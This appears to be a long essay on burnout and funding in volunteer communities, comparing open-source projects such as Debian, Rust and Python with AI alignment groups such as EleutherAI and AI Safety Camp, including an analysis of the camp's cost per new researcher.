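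These figures show that insecurity is common, at least among people who recently finished a fellowship, but they don't show how much of the distress it causes. A better test would be to ask researchers with permanent jobs and those on short grants the same questions about the same work. If people with secure jobs found it just as hard to stop thinking about work, the stakes would be a more likely explanation. The answer matters for volunteers because a community can offer some of them steadier funding, but can do little about how dangerous they think AI is.

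### What might help

Fairly good indirect evidence supports sharing maintenance. In Tidelift's 2023 report, 56% of those who had quit or considered quitting said that help finding an experienced co-maintainer might have kept them on a project, the same share as for more income. 64% chose that, help finding someone to take over some of their projects, or both. In the 2021 survey, one maintainer said they had stayed because they found good co-maintainers. These are stated wishes and a single anecdote, and nobody has tested the idea by giving some overloaded maintainers a partner and comparing them with others. But a second maintainer also protects a project against the loss of the first, so sharing the work would be worthwhile even if it reduced burnout less than maintainers expect.

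Maintainers need to choose helpers carefully, but a tired maintainer has good reason to accept help quickly and may have little energy left to check who is offering it. In an attack discovered in 2024, someone using a false name had spent about two years becoming a trusted co-maintainer of xz Utils, a widely used compression tool, and then hid a backdoor in it. The existing maintainer had been struggling to keep up, and other accounts had pressed him to hand over more control.

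For a research project, the equivalent is a second person who knows the work well enough to answer questions while the first is on holiday. This may be harder to arrange than in software. In an experiment on deception, for example, the second person needs to understand both how the code works and why the first counted an answer as deceptive.

Maintainers can also refuse more requests. Heath found that developers who avoided burnout spent little time on poorly prepared bug reports and put no more effort into reviewing code than its author had put into writing it. Maintainers can start doing this the same day without any funding, but it is hardest for those who feel guilty about saying no. A written policy may help them, since they can point to a rule instead of refusing each person themselves.

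Office space gives independent researchers company and informal feedback. The researcher who tried independent work for two months spent the first at home and the second at a desk in a local office, and said the office made a lot of difference. This is only one person's experience, and the second month might have gone better anyway. But offices in research hubs can make it harder to get away from the work. A student organizer who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an AI safety workspace in Berkeley, saw a fair amount of burnout. People there talked about AI over lunch, and some went home to housemates who worked on it too. An ordinary shared office in another city might provide company without these drawbacks, and would also suit researchers who can't move to a hub.

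Mentoring seems likely to help with the lack of feedback, though there is little evidence about its effect on burnout. A mentor can tell a researcher after two weeks that someone else has already tried their idea, sparing them months of doubt. But a short fellowship may only postpone the problem, since the mentor's support usually ends when the fellowship does. *Some advice on independent research* suggests finding collaborators and feedback early, and publishing results to stay accountable. Two independent researchers who read each other's drafts every month could get some of this feedback and accountability without a formal programme.

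The case for longer grants is mainly arithmetic. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance of renewal each time a grant ends. To stay funded for three years on six-month grants, they need five renewals, and the chance of getting them all is 33%. With one-year grants they need only two, and the chance rises to 64%. They also have to apply less often and can start projects that take longer than six months.

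The gain would be smaller if funders were more cautious about larger grants. A funder that makes a longer grant has to wait longer to stop supporting work that is going badly, and has less money for other applicants in the meantime. It could keep grants short and still reduce some of the strain by deciding on renewal three months before the money runs out, so that rejected researchers have time to find a job.

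## What happens when some contributors are paid

A grant can let one researcher leave a day job while the rest of the community keeps working unpaid. One prediction is that the community then gets more done, because a paid contributor can work 40 hours a week instead of four and has less reason to stop when the rent goes up. The opposite prediction is that pay causes unpaid effort to fall, an effect called crowding out.

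A paid contributor may see the work as a job and drop the parts that nobody pays for. People offered money for a task may also infer that it is harder or duller than it looked. Unpaid colleagues may do less too. Russ Allbery (2019), in *Distribution quote of the week*, called unpaid work for an organization that also has paid staff "hugely demotivating". Allbery volunteers for Debian but had little wish to volunteer for Ubuntu, a related operating system, because other people earn money working on it.

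In a larger community, a smaller drop in each volunteer's effort can cancel the gain from paying someone. If 20 volunteers each give a project four hours a week and the project pays one of them to work 40, it gains 36 hours. The other 19 give 76 hours in total, so they would have to cut their effort by almost half to cancel that gain. In a project with 200 volunteers, the other 199 give 796 hours, and a cut of less than 5% would be enough. A large community could therefore lose more than it gained without anyone noticing, unless the paid person did something that no volunteer would have done.

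### Paid and unpaid developers in Rust

Rust is a programming language that companies and volunteers develop together. Zhang and colleagues analyzed 112,969 commits to it, made by 4,117 people between 2010 and 2021. A core of 272 people, about 7%, made 80% of the commits. In this core, 55 people (20%) were paid developers and 217 were volunteers. Only about one in 20 of the other contributors was paid.

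| Median | Paid | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Core: commits per month | 10.5 | 4.4 |
| Other repeat contributors: commits per month | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Other repeat contributors: share of commits that add features | 28.6% | 20.0% |
| One-time contributors: lines changed | 15 | 6 |

Among core contributors, paid developers and volunteers made changes of similar size and kind, so the paid developers seem to have done the same work more often. Outside the core, paid developers were no more active than volunteers but added features more often, perhaps because their employers needed those features. When someone adds a feature and never returns, the maintainers have more code to look after.

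The researchers relied mainly on email addresses to infer who was paid. They counted someone with a mozilla.com address as an employee of Mozilla, the company where Rust began, and someone with a Gmail address as a volunteer. They then searched online for the 500 most active contributors and corrected the classification of 17. When they checked their classification with 53 developers, it was right for 94%. The most likely remaining error is counting employees who use private addresses as volunteers, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

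Zhang and colleagues also tested whether paid newcomers were more likely to become long-term contributors, defined as people who contributed for at least three years and ranked in the top fifth by number of commits in at least three of them. They ran a logistic regression on the 2,609 people who had joined early enough to qualify. The coefficient for being paid was 1.55, which means that the odds of becoming a long-term contributor were about 4.7 (e^1.55) times as high for paid newcomers as for unpaid ones.

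Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A newcomer with a 5% chance of becoming a long-term contributor has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 0.248, which is a chance of 0.248/1.248, or about 20%. The 5% starting chance is realistic for Rust, where 5.9% of men and 4.6% of women became long-term contributors. Given the standard error of the coefficient, the 20% could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 29%.

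Pay may not be the reason paid contributors stay, because companies hire people who are already committed. Four of the surveyed volunteers said that developers tend to become long-term contributors first and find a paying employer later. The regression adjusts for gender and first-month activity, but commitment may only become visible in the second year. The definition of a long-term contributor also favors paid people, because a volunteer who fixes one bug every month for six years may never reach the top fifth, while a full-time employee can easily do so.

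The study is evidence against the common worry that paid developers leave as soon as their employer has what it wants. The researchers had predicted that paid developers would be less likely to stay, but found that they were more likely to. Only seven of the 48 volunteers who answered their survey shared the prediction.

### Dunc-Tank

The Rust study cannot show how volunteers react when a project starts paying some of them, because companies employed Rust developers from early on. Debian, the volunteer operating system that had kept going while half of its early maintainers left, tried paying some of its volunteers in 2006.

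Debian had a history of late releases. Its release managers decide when a new version is ready and chase release-critical bugs, those serious enough to delay it. Anthony Towns, then the elected project leader, told the journalist Liz Tay that one release manager, Steve Langasek, was working up to 18 hours a day at his paid job. Towns and several other prominent developers set up a fund called Dunc-Tank to pay the release managers so they would have time for Debian. They kept it formally outside Debian because they expected an internal scheme to take six months of debate.

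Dunc-Tank went public on 19 September. It proposed to pay Langasek and the other release manager, Andreas Barth, $6,000 each for one month of full-time work, in the hope that version 4.0 would come out in December. The first donations came from Hewlett-Packard and Xandros, a company that sold a system based on Debian. Byfield's *Organization to pay Debian developers begins work* reports that some developers objected to payment on principle, while others thought the leader's involvement would make a private scheme look official.

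The dispute led to a vote on recalling Towns, with results released on 15 October. Voters kept him in office and wished the "unofficial" Dunc-Tank success. Towns had expected more people to support the recall. Some opponents started a parody called Dunc-Bank, whose members tried to find as many serious bugs as they could to delay the release.

According to Towns, release-critical bugs fell from 200 to 100 during Langasek's month and from about 100 to between 50 and 75 during Barth's. Barth reported fixing a couple of bugs a day, whereas a single bug had previously taken several days of spare time, though he had less time for his other duties. Debian still missed its 4 December target and released version 4.0 the following April.

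The bug counts are encouraging but weak evidence. They come from the person who started the experiment, and developers would have fixed some of those bugs anyway as the release approached. But Dunc-Bank was adding new bugs to the list at the same time, so the release managers may have achieved more than the totals show.

Towns thought the delay had several causes. One was that other developers didn't finish removing some firmware from the system's kernel until 5 January, which held up the installer. He conceded that this partly supported critics who thought the money should have gone to the people doing that work. An extra month of work does little to speed up a release if someone else is responsible for the task delaying it.

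The lasting argument was about the other volunteers. Barth wrote on his blog that "some people who used to do good work reduced their involvement drastically", well before his own paid month began. Byfield recounts in *Dunc-Tank continues to make splash* that another journalist turned this remark into a story about sabotage. Barth replied that the story did not reflect what he had said, and attributed the delay to the usual critical bugs. Pierre Habouzit, a developer, denied that anyone had undermined the release, but another developer, Joey Schultze, said that several people had lost motivation and several had left.

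None of them gave numbers, and a small effect would have been hard to see. If 1,000 developers gave an average of two hours a week, a 2% drop in the others' hours would have cancelled out the extra hours of one full-time release manager. Dunc-Tank therefore shows that paying two people can cause a bitter dispute and probably speeds up their work. It remains unknown whether Debian as a whole gained or lost hours.

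### Debian's later debate

Paid work became common in Debian anyway. O'Neil, Muselli and colleagues (2020) surveyed its contributors and users in late 2016 for *‘Open Source Has Won and Lost the War’*. Of the 253 full Debian Developers who answered the question about pay, 93 (37%) were paid to contribute, mostly by outside employers. Among all 928 contributors and users who answered, the share was 18%.

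One form of pay that Debian accepted was Long Term Support, in which companies pay a firm called Freexian to have Debian developers keep fixing security problems in old versions. *Re: paying people for Debian work* (Hartman, 2019) quotes the developer Holger Levsen, who said in a mailing-list discussion that Debian accepted this largely because all the money was handled outside the project. Sam Hartman, then project leader, replied that Dunc-Tank also seemed to have been outside Debian. So keeping the money separate can't be the whole explanation. Dunc-Tank's organizers included Debian's own leader, and they had already picked the two people to receive the money.

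Raphaël Hertzog, the founder of Freexian, had also helped run Dunc-Tank and drew a similar lesson in *paying people for Debian work* (2019). He advised against letting the project leader alone decide who gets money. He also thought there were many reasons to try again, and Debian had about $300,000 in the bank.

Allbery expected trouble even with a better procedure. In *Re: Realizing Good Ideas with Debian Money* (2019), he argued that if Debian paid some members for work that others did for free, it would be picking winners and losers. He thought it entirely plausible that Debian would end up with fewer resources than before if other volunteers felt as he did. By contrast, a candidate for project leader argued in a platform Debian published that year that large projects with unpaid contributors would find it increasingly hard to compete with projects whose contributors were all paid to work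 full-time.

The debate produced no scheme. The news site LWN concluded in *Paying (some) Debian developers* (2019) that members might agree to fund a clear, well-scoped project, but that nobody had proposed one. Hertzog later complained similarly that money Freexian had set aside for improvements to Debian was sitting unused because too few people came forward with a concrete plan. Finding someone to define a fundable task can be harder than finding the money.

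Gupta and Sánchez (2023), in *Analysis of the Debian Developer Survey (2022)*, report that 71% of respondents supported trying to pay existing contributors for long-awaited improvements, but only 28% were happy for Debian to hire people from outside. Freexian sponsored the survey, and 224 of 1,023 eligible members completed it, so people with an interest in funding may be overrepresented.

Support for paying contributors was weakest among the most active, at 59% of those who contributed almost daily compared with 78% of those who now contributed only sporadically. A project considering pay has more to lose from the daily contributors' disapproval, since losing one of them may remove as much work as losing a dozen occasional contributors.

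The survey also gives some support to the prediction that contributors would give more time if they were paid. Of the 145 people who wanted to do more for Debian, 112 said they could, or maybe could, if some of the work were paid. Only 18 respondents considered their current involvement unsustainable, and 13 of them thought pay would make it sustainable. These are statements of intent, and those who answered "maybe" were also saying that doing more would require important changes in their lives.

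### What sponsorship changes

While Debian's members were arguing about a committee that chose whom to pay, a developer's blog post, *Dunc-Tank, Debian, and crises in general*, described a different approach in FreeBSD, another free operating system. FreeBSD developers who wanted to be paid posted a web page stating the amount, and the community decided whether to give it.

GitHub Sponsors, launched in 2019, works in a similar way on a larger scale. Anyone can give money to a developer who enrolls, usually without assigning a task. Several studies have tracked developers before and after they enrolled or received money, and compared them with other developers over the same period. These comparisons give better evidence about cause than the Rust study or Dunc-Tank.

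*Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source* (Conti, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the prospect of being paid from actually being paid. After GitHub Sponsors launched, developers who enrolled at some point created 54% more new repositories, or project folders, each month relative to a random sample of other users. Only about a third of those who enrolled had received a sponsorship by June 2022, so many had only the prospect of money.

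The 54% is probably too high. The researchers picked the comparison users because they had been active in early 2018, and some of them would have become inactive over the next few years anyway. People who enrolled as late as 2022 had, by definition, stayed until then. The two groups had followed similar trends before the launch, which lessens the problem but doesn't remove it.

Conti and colleagues then looked only at developers who had enrolled. After a first sponsorship, developers created about 15% fewer new repositories than those who had received nothing. They also opened fewer issues, which are reports that describe faults or discuss changes, but their number of commits did not change significantly. GitHub at first matched donations, up to $5,000 in a developer's first year. The end of this matching made no detectable difference, so disappointment at small sums probably didn't cause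 the decline.

The researchers interpret this as crowding out, because people seemed to lose some of their own motivation to build new tools for the community. But a developer who writes as much code as before and starts fewer projects may be taking better care of existing ones. Medappa, Tunc and Li found some evidence for this in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, where sponsored developers reviewed more of other people's code and submitted about as much of their own as before.

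They also asked and answered fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other, so the extra maintenance may have partly replaced free advice they used to give strangers. Medappa and colleagues did find that payment crowded out new code among the developers most involved in the open-source community, who may be the people a volunteer project would most want to pay.

*Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) found that commits rose briefly around the time of a sponsorship, with no lasting growth. This suggests that sponsorship changes which tasks people choose more than how much they do. Sponsorship is a poor test of larger payments, though, because a donation that covers a few meals can't replace a salary the way $6,000 for a month's work can.

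Public grants are closer to salaries. According to GitHub's *We need a European Sovereign Tech Fund*, Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency put over €23 million into 60 open-source projects between 2022 and 2024, an average of about €380,000 each. There is little firm evidence on what such sums achieve, and Domenech Burin (2026) writes in *Measuring the Invisible* that whether public funding causes projects to last longer is empirically unresolved.

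### Effects on people who don't get the money

Sponsorship studies follow the people who receive money, but Allbery worried about those who don't. In *Incentivizing Crowds and Intergroup Spillovers*, Zhou, Hui and Kwon (2026) tested a version of this worry in the community that develops the programming language Python. In November 2013, a program backed by Microsoft and Facebook began paying $500 to $5,000 to the first person to report a previously unknown security flaw in Python. Python's maintainers judged the reports, so they did not claim the rewards. An outside panel had chosen Python without telling the maintainers in advance, so a change in the maintainers' enthusiasm cannot have prompted the program.

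Zhou and colleagues compared Python's maintainers with Java's from 2012 to 2019. After the rewards began, Python's maintainers reported fewer bugs than the comparison predicted. They also proposed fewer improvements, though nobody was paying outsiders for those. Outsiders did not make up the difference, so the total number of proposed improvements fell.

The researchers' preferred explanation is that the maintainers learned from hunting for bugs. Someone who searches unfamiliar code for a fault often notices something else to improve, and reading a stranger's report teaches less. Once outsiders had found the easier flaws, the maintainers had fewer reasons to look. The researchers found no sign that the maintainers had lost interest in Python or that outsiders' reports had overwhelmed them, so resentment may have played little part.

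Python was the only treated project in this comparison, so some other change in Python after 2013 could explain part of the result. The program also did what its backers wanted, since security flaws became harder to find. Still, the proposed mechanism would apply to research. If an alignment community paid outsiders to find cases in which a model lies, its own members might see fewer failures themselves and have fewer ideas about what causes them.

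### When one company supplies most of the work

Companies usually pay more contributors than a community fund could, but they can also withdraw them. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research that found domination by a single company made projects less likely to last. They contrast it with a study of Python packages that seems to have found company involvement helpful. Both findings could be right, because a project may benefit when several companies employ its contributors but suffer when it depends on one.

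Suppose a project's ten core developers are five volunteers and five employees of the same company, all working at the median rates from the Rust study. Each employee makes 52.5 commits a month and each volunteer makes 22, so the company supplies 70% of the core's work. If its managers change their plans, all of that work can stop in one week. A truck factor calculated from names would count the five employees as separate risks, although a single decision could remove them all. An alignment community with a single funder has the same weakness.

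There is little direct evidence about what happens after a company withdraws. Some employees stay when their employer leaves. Zhang and colleagues cite research on developers who make a career of open source and look for another company to pay for the same work. Rust had some protection against a withdrawal because its 250 paid developers came from 55 companies, though those figures don't show how evenly the companies shared the work.

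A dominant company can also drive people away while it stays with a project. In September 2021 Steve Klabnik, a prominent member of Rust's Core Team, wrote that the project needed a serious conversation about Amazon's involvement. He left the team around November, when Rust's entire moderation team resigned. The moderators said they were protesting against a Core Team that was accountable only to itself, a problem that volunteers can have as easily as employees. Many people in the community nevertheless blamed corporate influence.

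### Which work to pay for, and on what terms

Paid contributors often do the work that has deadlines or is ongoing. Debian used outside money for release management and for security fixes to old versions. In GNOME, a free desktop system, people affiliated with companies maintained 75% of the central modules, according to research that O'Neil and colleagues cite. Dias and colleagues found that employees in company-run projects did more of the management and documentation, while volunteers mostly tidied up existing code. Medappa and colleagues' finding that sponsored developers did extra reviewing fits the same pattern.

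Paying reviewers makes sense because few people review strangers' code for fun, and a paid reviewer shortens the wait for everyone else. Volunteers already choose the interesting tasks, so paying for those risks buying work the project would have had for free.

Debian's members did not fully agree with this reasoning. More than 80% of respondents in the 2022 survey approved of paying for new features in Debian's own software and infrastructure. Fewer than 40% approved of paying the people who process applications from new contributors, although a project loses future maintainers when it is slow to welcome newcomers. Of the teams the survey asked about, respondents most favored paying the security and Long Term Support teams, and least favored paying the committee that settles technical disputes and the managers who decide on membership. Members may find it easier to accept pay for producing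 something than for judging other people.

Gupta and Sánchez also asked what conditions would make members happy with paid work.

| Condition | Respondents who wanted it |
|---|---|
| Paid people plan and do the work in the open, and anyone in Debian can contribute | 88% |
| The work follows Debian's free-software guidelines | 86% |
| A volunteer always reviews or controls the work | 53% |
| The respondent has a fair chance to apply for similar funding | 47% |
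| No team consists only of paid people | 44% |
| Paid people never outnumber volunteers in a team | 29% |

Openness mattered far more to respondents than keeping paid contributors in the minority. Freexian publishes its paid hours person by person, so any volunteer can look up what a colleague is being paid for. The *debian lts report 2022 05* (2022) lists 14 paid contributors for that May, including one who worked 14.5 of 25 assigned hours and carried the rest over to June.

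Publishing the hours doesn't settle who gets to apply. Some critics have said that Long Term Support looks like a reward for Debian insiders, and that companies that pay Freexian have less reason to send their own employees to help. The rules for choosing tasks can also backfire. If a project pays only for work that no volunteer has picked up in six months, people have a reason to put off that work until they can be paid for it.

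Suppose a volunteer group that runs experiments on deception in AI models can afford ten paid hours a week. It could pay a member to answer reports of mistakes in its published results and rerun the code. Few members would do this work for pleasure, and everyone could see whether the reports were answered. If the group instead spent the money on one member's research idea, it would have to tell the others that theirs were worse. Even the experts in the *TASTE* study often disagreed about which proposal was better, so the members who lost out would have good reason to doubt the choice.

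## EleutherAI and AI Safety Camp over time

EleutherAI, now six years old, and AI Safety Camp, now eight, both depend on unpaid work and have had some paid staff. Both have lost founders, employees and money, so their histories are a rough test of whether alignment communities can recover from such losses.

### EleutherAI as a chat server

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened EleutherAI's Discord server in July 2020 for people who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, a language model that outsiders could not download. According to *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022), most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields, and nobody paid them to take part.

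By early 2022 EleutherAI had released the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and a series of models ending with GPT-NeoX-20B, which was for a time the largest open-source language model. That model is far behind today's, but outside researchers then had few other large models they could examine.

Training these models took more compute than hobbyists could buy. Phang and colleagues thank six donors of money or computing, including the cloud companies CoreWeave and Lambda Labs. A member usually ran the first experiments alone, recruited other volunteers, and then asked for a share of the donated compute once the plan was clear. EleutherAI's volunteers thus relied on a few companies' donations, whereas Benkler's theory of peer production assumed that contributors already owned the equipment.

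Members discussed alignment from the start, but it was a small part of what they published. One section of the server hosted technical discussions and reading groups, which led to a series of blog posts. Their interpretability research was still unpublished in 2022.

Phang and colleagues describe how hard it was to keep volunteers committed. People who were enthusiastic at first would gradually do less, or deliver assigned work late or not at all. When the parts of a research project depend on each other, one late member can badly delay a paper after everyone else has finished their work.

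Another drawback of working in public was that anyone could read the members' plans, so a company or university group with more resources could take an idea and publish first. This would hurt an unpaid researcher more than a salaried one, because credit is often an unpaid researcher's main reward. EleutherAI's members decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this risk.

Nearly all the discussion took place in searchable text, so a newcomer could read how a project had developed, including its failures, without finding someone to explain it. Phang and colleagues mention people with little computer science background who became core contributors or led projects within weeks. These are anecdotes from the community's own members, but the written records probably made it easier for others to take over when the founders left.

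### The founders leave and staff arrive

By early 2023, three groups had left to start their own organizations, EleutherAI reported in a review of the previous year and a half. Leahy and Black had founded Conjecture, an alignment research organization. Louis Castricato had started CarperAI, a lab that trained models on people's preferences, and Tanishq Abraham had started MedARC, which worked on medical uses of AI. Many other core members had taken jobs elsewhere.

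Research had continued despite the departures, and members had written 28 papers in those 18 months. Leahy and Black left to work on alignment, so EleutherAI's loss was not necessarily a loss for the field. Leahy credited the community with giving him the skills and friendships he needed for his next steps.

An AI community may have more trouble keeping its volunteers than Debian did. People who learn to train large models in their spare time gain a skill that companies pay well for, so the most successful volunteers are the most likely to get a job offer. EleutherAI's members said their main limitation was time, because doing advanced AI research on top of a forty-hour job was "unsustainable for most contributors". So they set up a non-profit institute, funded by donations and grants, and announced that over twenty regular contributors were now working full-time on research.

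Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit took charge of the institute. None of them had founded the chat server, but they already belonged to its community, like many of the people who rescue open-source projects. Leahy, who was a founder, joined the board. The server stayed open to the public, and anyone could still listen in on meetings.

EleutherAI gradually shifted from making large models available to studying them. Other organizations had begun to release large models, so EleutherAI no longer had to train one for researchers to study. In 2023 it released Pythia, a set of models saved at many stages of training, which let researchers see how a behavior develops. It also planned more projects on alignment and interpretability.

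EleutherAI now has three research groups, which work on safety, open infrastructure and the science of how models learn. The safety group studies safeguards for open-weight models, deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and models' ability to recognize when they are being tested. EleutherAI as a whole has produced over 200 papers.

EleutherAI's staff has not grown with its output. It had 15 full- and part-time staff in late 2026, compared with twenty-odd people in the 2023 announcement. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one counted contributors who were working full-time on research, some of whom may have been paid by another employer. EleutherAI still had enough money to run a small institute for more than three years, and some people continued to volunteer alongside the staff.

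### A research programme without a budget

In August 2025 EleutherAI ran its first Summer of Open AI Research (SOAR), an online event in which newcomers joined projects led by more experienced researchers. The idea came from a conversation in the server's off-topic channel about people who wanted to help but had no research experience. The organizers had little notice and no budget.

EleutherAI expected about 100 applications and got more than 500 in two weeks. It accepted 142 people for 12 projects, according to its retrospective. Two projects did not continue past the first week, and 99 participants were still active at the end.

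That is 70% of those accepted, a much higher rate than on Zooniverse, where most participants never returned for a second day. But SOAR's participants had applied for a place and knew when the event would end, whereas anyone could try a Zooniverse task out of curiosity. The result surprised the organizers, who expected more people to drop out the next year.

By the time of the retrospective, SOAR had led to at least four papers accepted at conference workshops. Judging by their titles, only the one about a guardrail to reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) might be close to alignment. The others are about continuing piano pieces, compressing audio for language models, and models' difficulty with spatial relations in images.

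The 12 projects included some on AI safety and interpretability, so more than one team may have worked on alignment, and a few more papers were under review. But SOAR is stronger evidence that an unfunded community can train beginners than that it can produce alignment research. One participant went on to a MATS fellowship and thought SOAR had made the difference to how their application looked.

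EleutherAI has since made SOAR an annual programme and took applications for a second edition in 2026. Some 2025 teams worked for several months after the event before they had a paper, so any papers from the 2026 edition are likely to appear mostly in late 2026 and 2027.

### AI Safety Camp and the FTX money

Linda Linsefors initiated the first AI Safety Camp in 2018 and co-founded the programme with Remmelt Ellen and others. Some early editions met in person, including the third, which was held at a hotel in Spain. The fourth moved online when the COVID-19 pandemic began. Ellen considers the third and fourth editions the weakest. Both ran on very little money, and he was burned out during the third.

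The camp's current format doesn't need famous mentors, because anyone with a project idea can apply to be a research lead. The organizers comment on the plan and, if they accept it, advertise the project. The lead then interviews applicants, chooses a team and works with it part-time for three months, usually from mid-January to mid-April. Giving individual feedback on every proposal is the main bottleneck, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC9 has ended and there will be an AISC10*. A larger edition therefore needs more of the organizers' time, even though the teams mostly run themselves.

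By July 2022 the camp had received $600,000 from three funders, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Camp*. Almost half, $290,000, came from the Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange went bankrupt that November. Bankruptcy administrators can try to recover gifts a company made before it collapsed, so the camp set aside $255,000 it might have to return.

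The frozen money included a year's salary for three people. The camp's operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Ellen decided to run the ninth edition, in early 2024, as volunteers. The camp still had $99,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that was for participants' stipends and could not pay the organizers.

The unpaid edition was the camp's largest, with 159 participants and only two organizers. About 250 people had taken part in the previous eight editions combined. Linsefors wrote that she and Ellen had proved that two people could run the camp if necessary. But they had relied partly on their savings, which were running out.

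### Living from appeal to appeal

The camp's organizers asked publicly for money in December 2023. In January 2024, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (Remmelt and Linsefors, 2024) warned that without funding there would be no tenth edition. One donor had given €5,000, and five others had offered $7,000 on Manifund, a crowdfunding site. The Manifund appeal had to raise $28,000 for a minimal edition, or those five donors would get their money back.

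The smallest budget in the organizers' funding case was about $58,000. Almost all of it was to pay two people $7,000 a month each for four months. It included no continuous support for teams once projects had begun. A fuller version, with a third organizer and stipends, would have cost $313,000.

AI Safety Camp eventually raised about $103,000 for its tenth edition. It reported that $65,500 came through Manifund, $7,500 from other private donors and $30,000 from individual grant recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, though the fund gave nothing in its main round. Applications rose 65% to 405, and the edition ran with 32 projects in early 2025.

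The camp was popular but still needed money, and in December 2024 its organizers were already asking for funds for the 11th edition. They argued that letting the camp stop would be a false economy, because once they had found other jobs, someone else would have to rebuild it from scratch. The argument is plausible, though a camp that can restart each January should be easier to revive than software whose users need fixes all year.

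Linsefors also decided to stop organizing. She said she was tired of it and wanted to do other things, and that she usually lost inspiration after running the same event a couple of times. More money might not have kept her. The camp planned to continue with Robert Kralisch, an independent alignment researcher, and Ellen, at a salary of $30,500 each if the appeal raised $40,000.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund did help the next time. Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI Safety Camp* lists a 2025 award of $90,000, plus up to $110,000 to match other donations, so part of the camp's funding depended on finding other donors. An AI Safety Camp fundraising page shows $20,000 raised toward the $110,000. By then, Kralisch had assessed 31 research proposals and accepted 19, and the camp still lacked a third organizer to replace Linsefors.

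The 11th edition ran from January to April 2026 with 27 public projects, according to AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*. Not all of them were alignment research as defined here. AI Safety Camp's list includes a study of when "probes", simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity, fail to detect concerning behavior, but also a YouTube channel about losing control of AI and a campaign to unite AI's critics.

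For the 12th edition, AI Safety Camp sought $126,000 to cover organizers' salaries and project costs. In late January 2026, its new Manifund page showed no donations toward a $20,000 minimum due by 6 March. A forum version of the appeal listed $50,000 in remaining matching funds, which suggests that donors had claimed about $60,000 of the match by then. It is unclear whether the camp raised enough. On its usual timetable, applications to join teams would open in November 2026 for a start in January 2027.

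### What one new researcher cost

In their January 2024 appeal, Remmelt and Linsefors said the camp created one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 it spent. The figure came from Arb Research, a consultancy the organizers had commissioned to assess the camp's impact.

Arb looked up the careers of 101 participants in the fourth, fifth and sixth editions. It found 21 who had published nothing on AI before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting their camp project or its direct continuation. Some of them already had research experience in AI or related fields and might well have published anyway. Excluding them, Arb counted eight people (7.9% of the 101) who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

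Arb also surveyed participants from all the editions and got 24 replies. Four people, or 17% of those who replied, said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, but people with strong opinions are more likely to answer. If the camp was pivotal for nobody else, the rate falls to four out of 249 participants, or 1.6%. Arb preferred the tracked group and estimated that 5% to 10% of participants became researchers and would not have joined the field without the camp.

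To work out the cost, Arb assumed 100 participants a year and took the organizers' proposed annual budgets, which ranged from $60,000 to $300,000.

| Proposed annual budget | 5 new researchers | 10 new researchers |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 each | $6,000 each |
| $300,000 | $60,000 each | $30,000 each |

The published range of $12,000 to $30,000 pairs the small budget with the low success rate and the large budget with the high one. This pairing makes sense if spending more on support turns more participants into researchers, but Arb had no evidence that it does. If the success rate does not depend on the budget, the range is $6,000 to $60,000. At the survey's most cautious rate of 1.6%, the range would be about $37,000 to $187,000.

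Even if Arb classified all 101 people correctly, eight successes in a sample of that size are compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%. The budgets were also proposals, and the ninth edition's organizers worked without pay.

The calculation also leaves out the participants' time. Team members in the 11th edition were each expected to work 10 hours a week, so 100 people would work about 13,000 hours in three months. At $20 an hour, their time would be worth $260,000, nearly as much as the larger budget. Not all of that is a training cost, since the teams were also trying to do useful research. But the camp looks cheap partly because volunteers provide most of its resources.

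Arb compared the result with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported many independent researchers. These grants cost an average of $53,000 for a year of training and about $80,000 for a year of an established researcher's work. The camp seems cheaper than either, but Arb cautioned that the programmes serve people at different stages. A grantee who has already spent a year on alignment may need different help from someone trying it for the first time.

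### Objections to the estimate

Readers raised several objections in the comments on the January 2024 appeal. Thomas Kwa pointed out that the camp had commissioned its own assessment, and Ellen agreed that this was a reason for caution. Arb had given the main analysis to Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, but his co-author had taken part in early editions.

Kwa's more important objection was to counting researchers at all. A few people produce most of the valuable work in a field, so he wanted to know the value of what the alumni had produced. Arb had decided not to judge this, because it thought the quality of safety research was too hard to assess. Its count therefore gives the same weight to someone who published one weak paper as to someone whose results changed the field.

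Kwa also noticed that only two of the papers the camp listed were from after 2021, and doubted that later editions were as good. Lucius Bushnaq, an alumnus, replied that the list contained only eight papers, so the slowdown was hard to distinguish from chance. Linsefors added that most of the camp's value came from what participants learned, and that many alumni had published work not on the list.

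Bushnaq, the donor who had given €5,000, was the alumnus Arb had singled out as having the greatest apparent impact among those who called the camp pivotal. In a later comment, he wrote that without the camp he would likely have entered the field a year or more later, and plausibly never. Two other alumni estimated that the camp had brought forward their full-time work by at least 12 and 18 months. Some of Arb's "new researchers" may therefore have entered the field anyway, but later, in which case the camp's effect on them was still useful but smaller than adding a whole career.

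Marius Hobbhahn, who had attended both the camp and MATS, thought MATS had helped him more but guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper. Another reader multiplied Arb's figure for the camp's cost per new researcher by 50 and got up to $1.5 million for MATS. Linsefors explained that Hobbhahn probably meant the cost per participant, which she put at $600 to $3,000 for the camp and guessed was about $50,000 for MATS. Arb found no estimate of how many MATS fellows would otherwise have stayed out of the field, so nobody could compare the two programmes' costs per new researcher.

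The most damaging objection came from Oliver Habryka, a potential funder who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund. The fund had supported earlier editions, and Habryka was happy with those grants. But he thought the later research leads were markedly worse than earlier ones, and he was excited about only a small fraction of the projects. He did not think the earlier results, which Arb had measured, were a guide to the new format.

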